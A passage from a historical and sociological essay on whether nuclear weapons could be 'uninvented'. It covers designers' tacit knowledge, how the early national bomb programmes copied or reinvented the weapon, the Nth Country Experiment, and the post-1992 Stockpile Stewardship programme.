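Designers corrected the codes by comparing them with nuclear tests, and did not use a new code until it could reproduce the results of old tests. They considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released came within 25% of it. Even a correct prediction didn't prove that a code was right, because a test mostly showed the total effect of everything that happened in a very short time. Several different models might fit that total, and a model that worked for one weapon could be badly wrong for the next.

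The designers called what filled the gap "judgement", an experienced person's feel for what would work and which parts of a code to trust. Judgement also covered how a weapon would respond to temperature, age, small variations in manufacture and other such factors. There were far too many of these to test one by one, since each test was expensive and politically sensitive.

Several designers called their work an art, though people in most trades tend to say this, as the previous section noted. One of them tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but gave up, explaining, "It's too dynamic."

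This is the most striking evidence in the interviews, but one failed attempt isn't enough to tell which of two things he meant. He may have meant that no text could capture the knowledge, or that the field changed too quickly for a text to stay useful. The second is one of the ordinary reasons that economists such as Cowan, David and Foray give for people not writing things down. If that was what he meant, the textbook would become easier to write once design stopped, as long as somebody wrote it while the designers were still around.

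The interviews have other limits, most of which MacKenzie and Spinardi point out themselves. They started with people who were well known outside the laboratories and asked interviewees to suggest others, which biased the sample towards senior staff. They couldn't ask everyone the same questions. They also kept to unclassified matters and did not ask about the design of particular weapons, so readers can't check whether a written rule would have done as well as a designer's judgement in a specific case.

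### How designers learned

The interviewees said that a new designer, even one with a background in the relevant physics, took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Few people ever completed that training. One interviewee put the number of good designers in the United States at about fifty in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy, with forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos. The difference between the two estimates suggests that even insiders had no firm standard for who counted.

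Younger designers learned by working with older ones. Colleagues who had been through many tests told them whether to trust their simulation results and their interpretations of experiments. Review by other designers was intense. A Livermore designer told an anthropologist that perhaps one proposal in twenty would reach a full nuclear test, and that he had seen men in tears over how their proposals were received.

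*TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos as an observer and researcher, describes how testing organised this apprenticeship. Designers did not build their own devices or run their own tests. When they released a design, a much larger group, including machinists, drillers, electricians and chemists, began test preparations that could take several years. A complicated test might involve hundreds of people, none of whom understood everything about it. A newcomer joined a small group of experts and, with experience, took on more responsibility and more of the risk. Another test was always coming, so beginners always had something to work on.

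Tests also showed which designers were competent. A senior designer at Los Alamos complained to the anthropologist that weapons design had never had an equivalent of the bar exam or medical boards. It hadn't needed one, he said, because "the important people were tested by nuclear test experience". Now that testing had stopped, he wondered who would certify the experts and their replacements.

All this shows that designers learned by apprenticeship, but not that they had to. Surgeons and judges also take many years to train, partly because they have so much explicit material to master. Nobody seems to have compared able physicists who had the complete files but no teacher with apprentices who had both.

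Someone without a teacher could also learn by trial and error, which is why MacKenzie and Spinardi predict reinvention and not permanent loss.

### Why surviving weapons and documents might not be enough

A country returning to nuclear weapons after a hiatus might still have blueprints, and perhaps even intact weapons, but its engineers could not simply make more of the same, because it is difficult to decide what counts as the same.

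George Miller and two colleagues at Livermore wrote in a 1987 report for Congress, "Documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication." The people in the production plants supplied what the documents left out, and no specification could have covered everything they did. For one cleaning step, engineers had tried several instruments and found none as good as the human eye for judging when a metal surface was ready.

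Parts also picked up small nicks and scratches as workers handled them. Most did no harm, but some would have affected the weapon. Throwing away or fully testing every marked part would have been far too expensive, so the plants sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided which defects mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

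Even a perfect set of drawings would go out of date, because suppliers go out of business, safety rules forbid a material, and a replacement that is supposed to be equivalent turns out to differ in some way. A weapon in storage also changes as its materials decay and corrode. Gusterson (2005), writing after American testing had ended, describes how the decision to use a new epoxy in an ageing weapon could frighten a design team unsure whether the weapon would still work.

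After a long hiatus, engineers could still see that a new part differs from an old one, but nobody would have the experience to tell them whether the difference matters. They could find out by testing, which would mean repeating some of the original development.

This is the strongest support for the claim that the surviving documents would not be enough. It applies best to people who want an exact copy of a sophisticated weapon. People who only want a bomb that explodes could make their own choices wherever the drawings are unclear, because the result would not need to match the original.

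### How long a hiatus would have to be

The fourth premise is not based on any measurement of how quickly a designer's judgement fades. The closest thing to a trial was a voluntary pause in testing that began in 1958 and lasted three years.

But the designers' figures on training allow a rough estimate. Suppose a designer becomes fully competent at 35, just as all work stops, and would have retired at 65. If work resumed within twenty years, a beginner could still spend ten years learning from that designer. After thirty years, everybody with experience would have reached retirement age, and after fifty or sixty, nearly all of them would be dead.

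On these assumptions, the last people who had ever done the work would be dead after about two generations. The normal training of successors would break down much sooner, perhaps within twenty years. Retired designers could still answer questions for a while after that, but they would be relying on memories of work they had not done for decades.

The estimate assumes that nobody practises at all. If a laboratory stops testing but keeps its designers busy running simulations and maintaining old weapons, only some of the skill will survive, and the estimate can't measure how much.

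### Did the designers have a reason to exaggerate?

When MacKenzie and Spinardi did their interviews, the United States was still testing nuclear weapons and governments were arguing about a comprehensive test ban. Most weapons designers opposed one. If the country could rely on their judgement only while they kept testing, that was an excellent reason to let them continue, and it made them very hard to replace.

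MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves. They accept that some of the testimony was part of a campaign against a ban, and single out the 1987 report to Congress. This is a problem for their case because much of their best material on manufacturing, including the remark about documentation and the count of scratched parts, comes from that report.

MacKenzie and Spinardi have two replies. First, the minority of people in the laboratories who supported a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. One of them, the Los Alamos veteran J. Carson Mark, told them in an interview that the designers of some components of the early bombs almost had to be present when the bombs were put together, because nobody else understood how the parts worked. Second, none of the laboratories' computer specialists they interviewed claimed that good enough software could replace judgement, though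 they might have been expected to, and some gave convincing reasons why it could not.

These replies help, but the agreement of the ban's supporters is weaker evidence than it looks. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* points out that supporters of a ban had argued since the early 1950s that it would slow the arms race by limiting countries' ability to develop new weapons. Opponents argued that without tests the country would lose the expertise behind its deterrent. Both sides could use the claim that design skill depends on testing, so neither had much reason to challenge it.

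The computer specialists are more credible because they spoke against their own professional interest. But they worked for the same laboratories and would have suffered from the same cuts.

Spinardi (1998) later argued in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that people can always dispute what tacit knowledge consists of and how much it matters, and that their disagreements tend to follow their interests. This applies equally to weapons designers and to anyone who would like the weapons to be forgotten.

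Designers' later remarks, made when they had less to gain, suggest that they at least believed it. After testing had stopped, Los Alamos staff joked to the visiting anthropologist that they were relics and dinosaurs. A senior engineer, worried that younger staff could not carry out a test if ordered to, asked her how to "save a dying culture". At a 1993 discussion among 22 leading current and former staff, one participant suggested that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons altogether. If that was a bargaining position, it was a risky one for people whose jobs depended on the decision.

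Sincere experts can still be wrong about their own skills, like the biologists who thought beginners needed a mentor to learn to grow cells. The laboratories' practices are therefore the safest evidence. They spent years training each designer, had experienced colleagues review every design, and paid designers to look at reports of scratches month after month. These practices were expensive, and the laboratories are unlikely to have kept them up for decades just to win an argument about testing.

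### Crude weapons and refined ones

A different objection is that even if everything the designers said is true, it applies only to the kind of weapons they worked on. The American military wanted as much explosive power as possible from a small, light weapon, and the two laboratories competed to provide it. This pushed designs towards what some designers called "the cliff", where a small change in conditions could make a weapon perform far worse than expected. Everyone MacKenzie and Spinardi spoke to agreed that such designs needed experienced judgement.

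Older and simpler weapons had wider margins. One Livermore veteran said that "much of the physics of nuclear weapons is quite forgiving", and people in the laboratories disagreed about how much judgement a basic design required. All but the oldest interviewees had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons, so they had little direct experience of simple ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that what these designers said about their own work may not apply to simpler weapons.

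The argument therefore has two parts that the five premises do not separate. The interviews are good evidence that a country could lose the ability to design advanced weapons, or to be sure that its existing ones still work. They provide much less evidence about whether a determined government could build a large, inefficient bomb after a long break, which is the more important question for disarmament.

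## What copying the bomb took, and why uninvention is a matter of degree

A country with the documents, competent engineers and fissile material should be able to build a nuclear weapon quickly if documents are enough. If much of the skill is tacit, it should struggle, and its weapon may differ from the original. No country has tried this after a two-generation hiatus, but several have built weapons with little or no help from anyone who had built one before. MacKenzie and Spinardi use the history of these programmes as their third kind of evidence, after wartime Los Alamos and the interviews with designers.

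At first sight, the history seems to count against the claim that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, because a craft that people could learn only from a master should not have spread so easily. By 1995 five countries besides the United States had set off nuclear explosions, two more could have done so, and South Africa had given up the ability. Governments had tried to stop weapons scientists from moving between countries, and most of the programmes seem to have managed without scientists from abroad. Every foreign programme's first test also appears to have worked.

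MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that each country had to reinvent much of the bomb. The table gives their approximate dates for the five best-documented programmes.

| Country | Work began | First atomic test | Years taken | Significant contact with experienced designers? | Began by copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
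| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

No country built its first bomb faster than the United States did, not even the two that set out to copy the American bomb. This is surprising if the hard part was finding out how to build one, since the later programmes all began with more information.

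But the figures reflect more than weapon design. Every country in the table also had to produce its own fissile material, which was usually the bigger job. China's programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned the basics of finding and refining uranium. If a country's designers had finished after two years and then waited three more for plutonium, the table would still show five years.

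The countries also differed in money and urgency, and the starting dates are rough. The Soviet Union, for example, already had a small project during the war. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that one can't work out from these dates how long it takes to design a nuclear weapon. The details of what each programme found difficult are more useful than the total times.

### The Soviet copy

Nobody on the Soviet bomb team had worked at Los Alamos, but the team had documents from Klaus Fuchs, who had. Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, went there with a group of British scientists, worked on central parts of the plutonium bomb and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it. In the second half of 1945, Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, and a few trusted colleagues received these documents. They had already begun their own design but decided that copying the American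 bomb would be safer.

Copying the bomb took the Soviet team four years, even though Stalin gave the project enormous priority. When Khariton named 70 people he wanted for the first design centre, somebody asked him why he needed so many, but in the end he needed many times that number. The physicists had little manufacturing experience, and in 1948 General N. L. Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, came in to run the engineering. The weapon they tested was, by their own account, very close to the American one but not identical.

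Khariton later wrote that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. As the man in charge of the project, he had an obvious reason to say that his colleagues had earned their bomb rather than stolen it. Anyone working from stolen papers would want to check them for errors, which could also explain the repetition.

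The documents did save some effort. With them and the published Smyth Report, the Soviet team was confident enough to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. The Soviet Union also spent a large part of the four years building an atomic industry, which it would have needed however skilled its designers were.

The Soviet case shows that a detailed description of a working bomb was not enough for a small team to build another one, even with very good physicists. It doesn't show how much of the missing knowledge was tacit.

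### The British copy

The British had an advantage over the Soviet team because more than twenty British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. A 1946 American law ended the collaboration, and the next year Britain started its own project to copy the same plutonium bomb.

The British scientists had agreed to leave their written records behind, so they wrote a working manual from memory, hoping it would let Britain duplicate the bomb "without all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs, who had not left his records behind, was especially helpful.

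The manual listed the components and explained the principle clearly, but its authors knew much less about how to make the parts. They had worked in many divisions of the laboratory but not on everything, and their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy, for instance, was sketchy. They ran into practical problems even in areas where they had felt confident. Engineers had to invent some of the manufacturing techniques, and the women on the production line then had to practise and perfect them.

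Britain's planners had underestimated the task, much as the planners of Los Alamos had. In November 1944 they expected the country's whole postwar atomic research establishment, including work on reactors, to need fewer than 400 people. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of whom worked only on weapons. The team solved some serious problems just before the first test that October.

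The bomb they built also differed from the American one. The Americans had put their bomb together on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon on board. In September 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, reluctantly changed the design, and in 1951 the team changed it again. They did this even though they strongly wanted to keep what one of them called "the safe feeling" of making something known to work.

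This is not a very good example of a failure to duplicate the bomb, although MacKenzie and Spinardi count it as one. The British departed from the original because they wanted a different safety procedure, and an engineer with perfect knowledge of the American bomb might have done the same. The change does show how a small difference in requirements can turn copying into design. Once Penney had altered the weapon, the American test no longer proved that it would work, and a team had to spend weeks or months using mechanical calculators to estimate how the new version would behave.

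Britain also took a year longer than the Soviet Union, although it had people who had worked at Los Alamos and the Soviet Union had only documents from there. If personal contact mattered most, Britain should have finished first. It may have been slower because it spent less on fissile material and other parts of its government were unwilling to release skilled staff.

Another possible explanation is that twenty or so people could not carry home the skills of a laboratory that had employed about 3,000. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis concludes that in both countries tacit knowledge "didn't so much move as it was invented anew". These explanations are hard to tell apart because there are so few cases and they differ in so many ways.

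France and China had no veterans of wartime bomb design and, as far as anyone knows, no design to copy. Some French physicists had worked on the wartime project, but they had worked on producing fissile material, not on weapons. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype, then broke the promise. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers who visited them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Both countries still built a bomb, and practical engineering seems to have given them more trouble than nuclear physics.

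### Livermore and Pakistan

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, did not have to produce its own fissile material, so its early history shows more directly how long design takes. When it opened in September 1952, staff with the right security clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written. But few of them had designed a weapon, and poor relations between the two laboratories made it hard to work together.

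Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed. The first explosion was too weak to bring down the tower that held the device. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

Livermore deliberately chose not to copy Los Alamos, and its first two devices, which failed, used an untried material. The more cautious foreign programmes succeeded the first time. Livermore's failures are therefore good evidence that competent people find it hard to invent a new kind of weapon, even when they have all the existing documents, but weak evidence about whether the same people could have copied an old one.

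Pakistan may be a better test of copying. American officials have said China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master part of it. One official reportedly said having a recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis, also relying on news reports, adds that in 1982 China supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks the gift did little to speed up the programme.

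If all this is true, Pakistan was slow even with a proven design and some of the material, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would predict. However, the evidence comes from unnamed officials and the press, and Pakistan kept its programme secret, so nobody outside it can say how hard the engineers were trying at any given time or how good the documents were.

### Iraq and bought equipment

All these programmes except perhaps Pakistan's had to make many of their own tools. A later programme could buy more of them, and a good enough machine can replace the skill of someone who did the job by hand. Sociologists call such a machine a black box, meaning a device that people can use without knowing how it works.

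Dennis gives an example from biology. When the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Now laboratories buy a PCR machine and train people to use it. If manufacturers had built every bomb-making skill into machines in the same way, a hiatus would do much less damage.

By the early 1990s anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used twenty years earlier, and commercial versions of some of the laboratories' programs were widely available. Other specialised equipment was also on sale, but it was harder to get and buying it was more likely to attract attention.

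International inspectors examined Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in unusual detail after the 1991 Gulf War, and MacKenzie and Spinardi treat the programme as something like an experiment. It seems to have begun in the mid-1970s. It had plenty of money, a fairly large technical workforce and ample computing power. Its staff had searched the published literature thoroughly and obtained software relevant to weapons. They had also bought advanced equipment from companies in Germany, the United States, Britain and elsewhere, although some purchases never reached Iraq.

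By 1991 Iraq still had no bomb. One assessment described a "lack of skilled personnel" as its "nuclear Achilles heel". Iraqi scientists had to develop much of the technology themselves, despite everything they had bought. They had produced at least five designs, but none was finished and practical. An inspector said he wouldn't want to be nearby if the one they were considering fell off a desk. David Dorn, a leading American weapons designer, judged the designs "all primitive", though each was better than the one before.

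The result is less clear than it sounds because Iraq had other problems. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that was probably meant to supply Iraq's plutonium, which left Iraq with the harder job of enriching uranium. It never produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb, so it would not have had one in 1991 even with excellent designers. Experts also disagree about how close the programme was to success when the Gulf War interrupted it. Its designs improved steadily, which suggests that Iraq's scientists were learning the work without a teacher.

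MacKenzie and Spinardi can fairly conclude that the equipment on sale by 1991 still required skill, but not that a lack of skill would have stopped Iraq for good or that later equipment would require the same skills.

Iran's work on centrifuges, which enrich uranium, shows how small such a gap can be. Physics Today reports that Iranian engineers had all the materials they needed, but many of their centrifuges went out of balance and disintegrated. They eventually found for themselves that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance the machines. This probably delayed them by weeks. In Collins's terms this knowledge was relational, since an experienced engineer could have supplied it in one sentence.

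### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Livermore itself. In the spring of 1964, four countries had nuclear weapons and China was about to become the fifth. American officials wanted to know how far the weapons could spread, and whether the next country (the "Nth") would need any secrets to build them. To find out, the laboratory hired three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about how nuclear weapons worked, and asked them to design one using only unclassified sources, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026).

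The three began by reading whatever they could find in the university library on explosives and nuclear physics. They got a lot of help from publications that the American government had released under Atoms for Peace, a programme to spread civilian nuclear technology. They worked part-time for three years, wrote computer models on punched cards and carried out a few controlled explosions. For any other test, they gave an intermediary a written description. Experienced weapons designers, whose names they never learned, calculated what would have happened and sent back the result.

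They submitted their design in 1967, but at first nobody told them whether it was any good. They went on a lecture tour of government agencies and laboratories, and after the last talk a weapons designer told them that their bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang", about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

Nautilus concludes from this that would-be nuclear states are limited by fissile material, not scientific know-how. The experiment does count against the view that bomb design is a secret art. The three had no mentor and needed only three years of part-time work. Livermore's own designers say the skill takes five to ten years of apprenticeship to learn properly, though they were learning to make far more refined weapons.

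However, the three physicists produced only a paper design. They never had to make or machine fissile material, manufacture components to the necessary standard, find suppliers, or assemble and test a bomb. The British and Soviet teams had most of their trouble with this sort of work. The physicists also had no workforce to organise, whereas Khariton needed many times his 70 people.

The Livermore physicists also had help that a real country would lack. They could ask a question and get a reliable answer from people who had seen real tests, whereas a team learning by trial and error has to pay for each trial and may misread the result. The answers contained no instructions, but they gave the physicists the benefit of other people's experience. After a long hiatus, nobody with that experience would be left to answer.

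The final verdict has the same weakness. Nobody built the bomb, so "a pretty impressive bang" was an expert's prediction. It was probably correct, since the experts had no obvious reason to overrate a design by three beginners. But an Nth country without such experts would have to trust its own calculations or test the design.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that good physicists can work out a basic design from public sources. It doesn't show how long their country would need to turn the design into a weapon, and most of the tacit knowledge seems to be in that step.

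### Three reasons not to overstate the argument

One of the three physicists said later that their big advantage over the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, was that "we knew it could work". MacKenzie and Spinardi give this as the first of three reasons not to exaggerate how much a hiatus would achieve.

People give up on a difficult task much sooner if they suspect it is impossible. During the war, physicists in France, Germany and the Soviet Union were less confident that a bomb could be built than those in Britain and America, and the German and Soviet governments did not think it feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a crash programme. Britain's test in 1952 showed the French that a country could build a bomb without being a superpower, and China's in 1964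 showed poorer countries that they could build one without being highly industrialised.

Later programmes also knew which approaches had succeeded, so they could put their resources into one. It is hard to imagine people forgetting any of this. A country that wanted the bomb after two generations without weapons work would have lost the skills but would still know that a sustained effort can succeed.

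The second reason is that people also learn the relevant skills outside weapons laboratories. The nuclear power industry needs specialists who can handle radioactive metals and predict how a chain reaction will behave. Electrical engineers and explosives experts do related work in other civilian and military industries. Some people who joined the first American and Soviet bomb projects had gained useful experience in wartime explosives research.

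Physics Today reports that countries have acquired these skills by sending some of their own scientists abroad early on, often to civilian laboratories, and bringing them home to build up a programme and train others. They have almost never recruited foreign weapons designers. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Most of what South African scientists learned abroad concerned peaceful uses.

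This considerably weakens the idea of a hiatus. If weapons work stopped everywhere but reactors kept running, reactor engineers would keep practising and teaching part of the craft. Nobody has measured how large that part is, but a country whose nuclear industry had survived would be much better placed to build a bomb than one starting with only written records.

The third reason is that there may be an easier way to make a crude weapon than anyone is known to have tried. Almost every programme has treated its first bomb as a step towards a better arsenal, so the designers wanted to learn from it as well as set it off. Fissile material was also so expensive that it made no sense to save money on design. A group that obtained the material and wanted only an explosion might be able to skip much of the work.

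In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, warned that a terrorist group with fissile material could build a bomb using readily available tools and published information. Edward Teller, the founder of Livermore, called the idea of a bomb secretly made in somebody's garage a myth. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which still concluded that terrorists could build a weapon, but said they would need expertise in several quite different fields and that even experienced people could run into substantial problems. MacKenzie and Spinardi find the later account more convincing, but say they can't rule out the earlier one because there is no direct evidence either way.

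### The step to hydrogen bombs

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off a second and usually far more powerful reaction. MacKenzie and Spinardi think it may require less tacit knowledge than an atomic bomb, although it is more advanced. The designers they interviewed were more confident that explicit knowledge was adequate for this part of the work.

The dates also support this. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five, China three and France eight, so only France was slower than the United States. By contrast, every later country took longer than the United States to develop an atomic bomb.

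Still, the comparison does not prove much about skill. The Americans lost time because their early ideas for a hydrogen bomb might not have worked, while the later countries knew that one was possible. Those countries also had laboratories full of people who had recently built an atomic bomb. They may have been quick because moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb takes little tacit knowledge, or because they had just acquired a lot of it.

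Whichever is right, a country returning to nuclear weapons after a hiatus should expect the longest delay at the beginning. Each later stage may take less effort to relearn.

### How much longer would it take?

There are too many qualifications for a yes-or-no answer to whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented. Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but will cause more early failures and make it slower and more expensive.

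He does not say how much time, but the Manhattan Project gives a rough upper limit. It took about three years, so a rich country working with wartime urgency would need about that long even if reinvention were as hard as the original invention. That is less encouraging for disarmament than the word "uninvention" implies. Other countries might take the nine years China took, or never finish. A hiatus could plausibly add years to a rearmament effort, but nothing in the history of these programmes suggests it would add generations.

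Even a few extra years would help intelligence agencies catch a secret programme, but the delay would matter less if a country rearmed openly and its rivals could do nothing about it.

The answer also depends on which weapon a country wants, as two statements by the arms control specialist Christopher Ford show. Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that anyone who can build nuclear weapons from scratch once can do it again, and that it would be "vastly easier that second time". But in 2010 he wrote that weapons design can be very hard to relearn.

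The two statements are compatible because they concern different tasks. In the 2010 paper, which Foreign Policy In Focus quotes, Ford says there are many levels of knowledge about weapons design. Some experts he interviewed doubted that a workforce that had never built or tested the current American weapons could reproduce them quickly and reliably. His 2024 remark is about making any bomb at all. He says the difficulty, time and expense of rearming are "matters of degree".

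Ford also questions whether governments should want disarmament to be hard to reverse. After the Cold War the United States kept some retired warheads in storage in case the world became more dangerous. Ford argues that it would have cut its arsenal more slowly without this reserve. If he is right, a state may be more willing to give up its weapons when it believes it will keep the skills to make them.

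Ritchie agrees with Ford that nobody can guarantee permanent disarmament, and that a state determined enough to rearm could probably do it. He therefore treats irreversibility as a spectrum. At one end, a state has taken its warheads apart but kept the components, factories and staff. Further along, it has given up every means of producing nuclear weapons. Ritchie also includes limits on civilian reactors, since a country with reactors would find it easier to rearm. The University of York, where he works, describes his premise as being that deeper and wider disarmament is harder to reverse.

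He borrows a distinction between "total" irreversibility, which is unattainable, and "adequate" irreversibility, which a state can increase step by step. Whether irreversibility is adequate depends on a state's intentions as well as its ability to rebuild. A country that has come to see nuclear weapons as shameful might not rebuild them even if it could do so within a year, while a frightened country might be willing to spend ten years rebuilding them.

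Ritchie also distinguishes weak from strong decline. In weak decline, people stop producing or using a technology, but the materials, institutions and skilled staff remain, so restarting can be straightforward. In strong decline, the staff have gone, nobody has replaced them and the materials may no longer exist. Uninvention, in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense, would be part of strong decline. It would also become apparent only slowly, because most of the skills and equipment survive for some time after the work stops.

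The spectrum is useful for ranking disarmament plans, but it does not measure how much they differ. A government can use it to see that closing the factories makes rearmament harder than storing the warheads does, but not whether rearming would take six months longer or six years longer. Estimating that would require evidence about how fast particular skills fade, which Ritchie does not claim to have.

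In *Invention and Uninvention in Nuclear Weapons Politics* (2016), Mike Bourne criticizes how people use these two words in arguments about disarmament. There are good reasons to be wary of them. The Soviet, British, French and Chinese teams all did some inventing of their own. A weapons complex does not last by itself, as Ritchie says, and the countries that have the weapons keep them only by continuing to train people, repair warheads and pay for laboratories. "Uninvention" obscures both facts by making it sound as if somebody invented the bomb once, in 1945, and the only remaining question is whether anyone can undo it.

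"Uninvention" is still a convenient word, but a claim that a hiatus would uninvent nuclear weapons is too vague to test unless it specifies the kind of weapon, what other work the country's engineers did during the hiatus, and roughly how many years the loss of knowledge would add to redeveloping the weapon.

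## What happened to weapons knowledge after nuclear testing stopped

On 23 September 1992, physicists and engineers from Los Alamos set off a nuclear test called Divider in the Nevada desert. It was the last American test before a moratorium of more than thirty years. The government had cancelled its orders for new nuclear weapons that June. Martz (2014), in a Los Alamos paper, writes that the laboratory went from designing weapons for the stockpile to maintaining the ones it had, and lost nuclear testing, its designers' most important tool.

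The years since 1992 are a partial trial of accidental uninvention, the loss of skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a test ban could cause. The trial is only partial because the laboratories kept their designers, files and computers, and continued to hire and train newcomers. If skill was lost even under those conditions, a full hiatus would presumably be worse, but the survival of skill would tell us much less about what would happen if all weapons work stopped.

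### The pause of 1958 to 1961

The laboratories had gone without tests once before. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing late in 1958, and the Americans and Soviets resumed in September 1961. During the pause, American designers relied on calculations. By the usual account, they came to trust their computer codes too much, and the later tests exposed errors they had missed.

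Nuclear tests were the only way for a whole laboratory to find out it was wrong. MacKenzie reports that results sometimes fell well short of predictions for reasons designers couldn't explain, and that the laboratories ran between 10% and 30% of American tests to check their understanding of the physics rather than to try out a weapon design.

Without tests, designers can still compare calculations, or compare opinions with colleagues. These may agree more closely as everyone uses the same codes, without getting any closer to what a weapon would do. Designers can therefore become more confident while their judgement gets worse, with nothing to warn them.

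This problem is different from the one caused by retirement, because very few designers can have retired or died in three years. The people who became overconfident were mostly those who had run the earlier tests.

The episode is weak evidence, though. Some of the errors were probably in the codes before the pause, and regular testing might only have found them sooner. Computers in 1958 were also very limited. And the story was useful to anyone who opposed a later ban.

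*On the cessation of US Nuclear Testing* (1991), an essay on a personal blog by somebody who seems to have worked with weapons designers, gives two opposite predictions about what would happen the next time testing stopped. The writer expected inexperienced designers to favour weapons that were sure to work, which are often bigger and cruder, and to pay less attention to safety and security. Older colleagues who remembered the earlier ban feared that, without tests to show whether designers were right, refitting old weapons would turn into "Liar's Poker", a game of bluff.

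### What the laboratories got in exchange

When the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson started his fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, its managers were insisting that nobody could be sure of ageing weapons without testing them. According to his *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* (Institute for Advanced Study), only one person inside the laboratory, the veteran designer Ray Kidder, disagreed publicly. Kidder told Congress that experienced judgement and rebuilding weapons as they aged would be enough.

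The 1992 moratorium still allowed up to fifteen more tests. In May 1993 the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, called a two-day meeting to hear why the laboratories needed them. The directors brought a full-size model of a nuclear weapon, sliced in half, to teach her the basics. They were dismayed that she had also invited Kidder and two other physicists who favoured a ban.

Gusterson interviewed ten of the people present, including O'Leary. They gave different accounts but all agreed that the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director said the laboratories could keep the stockpile reliable without testing if they received as much money as they had when they were testing.

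The end of testing led to a programme called Stockpile Stewardship, which cost $4.5 billion a year at first and later more than $8 billion. It funded supercomputers, a giant laser at Livermore, a machine at Los Alamos for studying implosions, and underground experiments with plutonium that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Very few fields that lose their central experiment get comparable funding to make up for it.

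Within a decade, Livermore went from calling nuclear tests essential to calling them unnecessary. This makes the designers' earlier testimony against a ban look less credible. But the laboratories had been given billions of dollars to find a substitute for testing, and they may have found one, or they may now be overconfident. Only a nuclear test, which the programme is meant to avoid, could settle the question.

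Kidder didn't like the outcome either. He had wanted the laboratories to replace old weapons with identical copies of designs that had already passed their tests, which is closer to what Russia does. Under Stockpile Stewardship, weapons change a little with each refurbishment, and scientists judge whether the changes matter. Kidder's plan would rely less on designers' judgement and more on the production plants' ability to reproduce the old designs exactly.

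### Designers who have never seen a test

*Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002) describes how weapon designers' work changed at Los Alamos. During the Cold War, the military usually replaced a weapon after 15 to 20 years, so the average age of the stockpile never exceeded 15 years. Designers spent most of their time on the next weapon. After 1992, they had to decide whether a defect in an old weapon mattered. "We are assessors," one designer told McNamara, adding that some of his colleagues disliked the idea.

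Assessing old weapons takes judgement too, though of a somewhat different kind from designing new ones. In 1992 nobody had much experience of keeping weapons indefinitely, so the test-era designers could not simply teach this skill to their successors. The two groups had to develop much of it together.

Los Alamos also had to replace the apprenticeship that testing used to provide. In the late 1990s a group of its designers set up TITANS, a two-year classified course for new recruits that ended with a thesis and an oral examination by senior designers. McNamara sat in on classes in 1999 and describes them in *TRUTH is Generated HERE*. The lecturers, some of whom had worked on weapons since the 1960s, mixed the physics with stories of embarrassing failures and of designers who made a hopeless idea work. She thinks the stories mattered because they gave newcomers a place in a community whose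 main activity had ended before they arrived.

The recruits she met seemed keen, but at Livermore one of Gusterson's interviewees compared looking after the stockpile to "polishing turds". Enthusiasm matters for preserving a skill because a laboratory can't train good people who would rather work somewhere else.

Gusterson divides the history of weapons science into charismatic, routine and virtual periods. In the virtual period, new designers see explosions only on screens and have never had a test prove them wrong. In *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality*, published in The MIT Press Reader, the sociologist Sherry Turkle reports her conversations with new designers and senior scientists in the early 2000s. The senior scientists compared young designers immersed in simulation to drunk drivers, who show less judgement but think they are doing fine. A senior designer had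 made the same comparison to Gusterson in 1995, and there was a similar worry in 1958.

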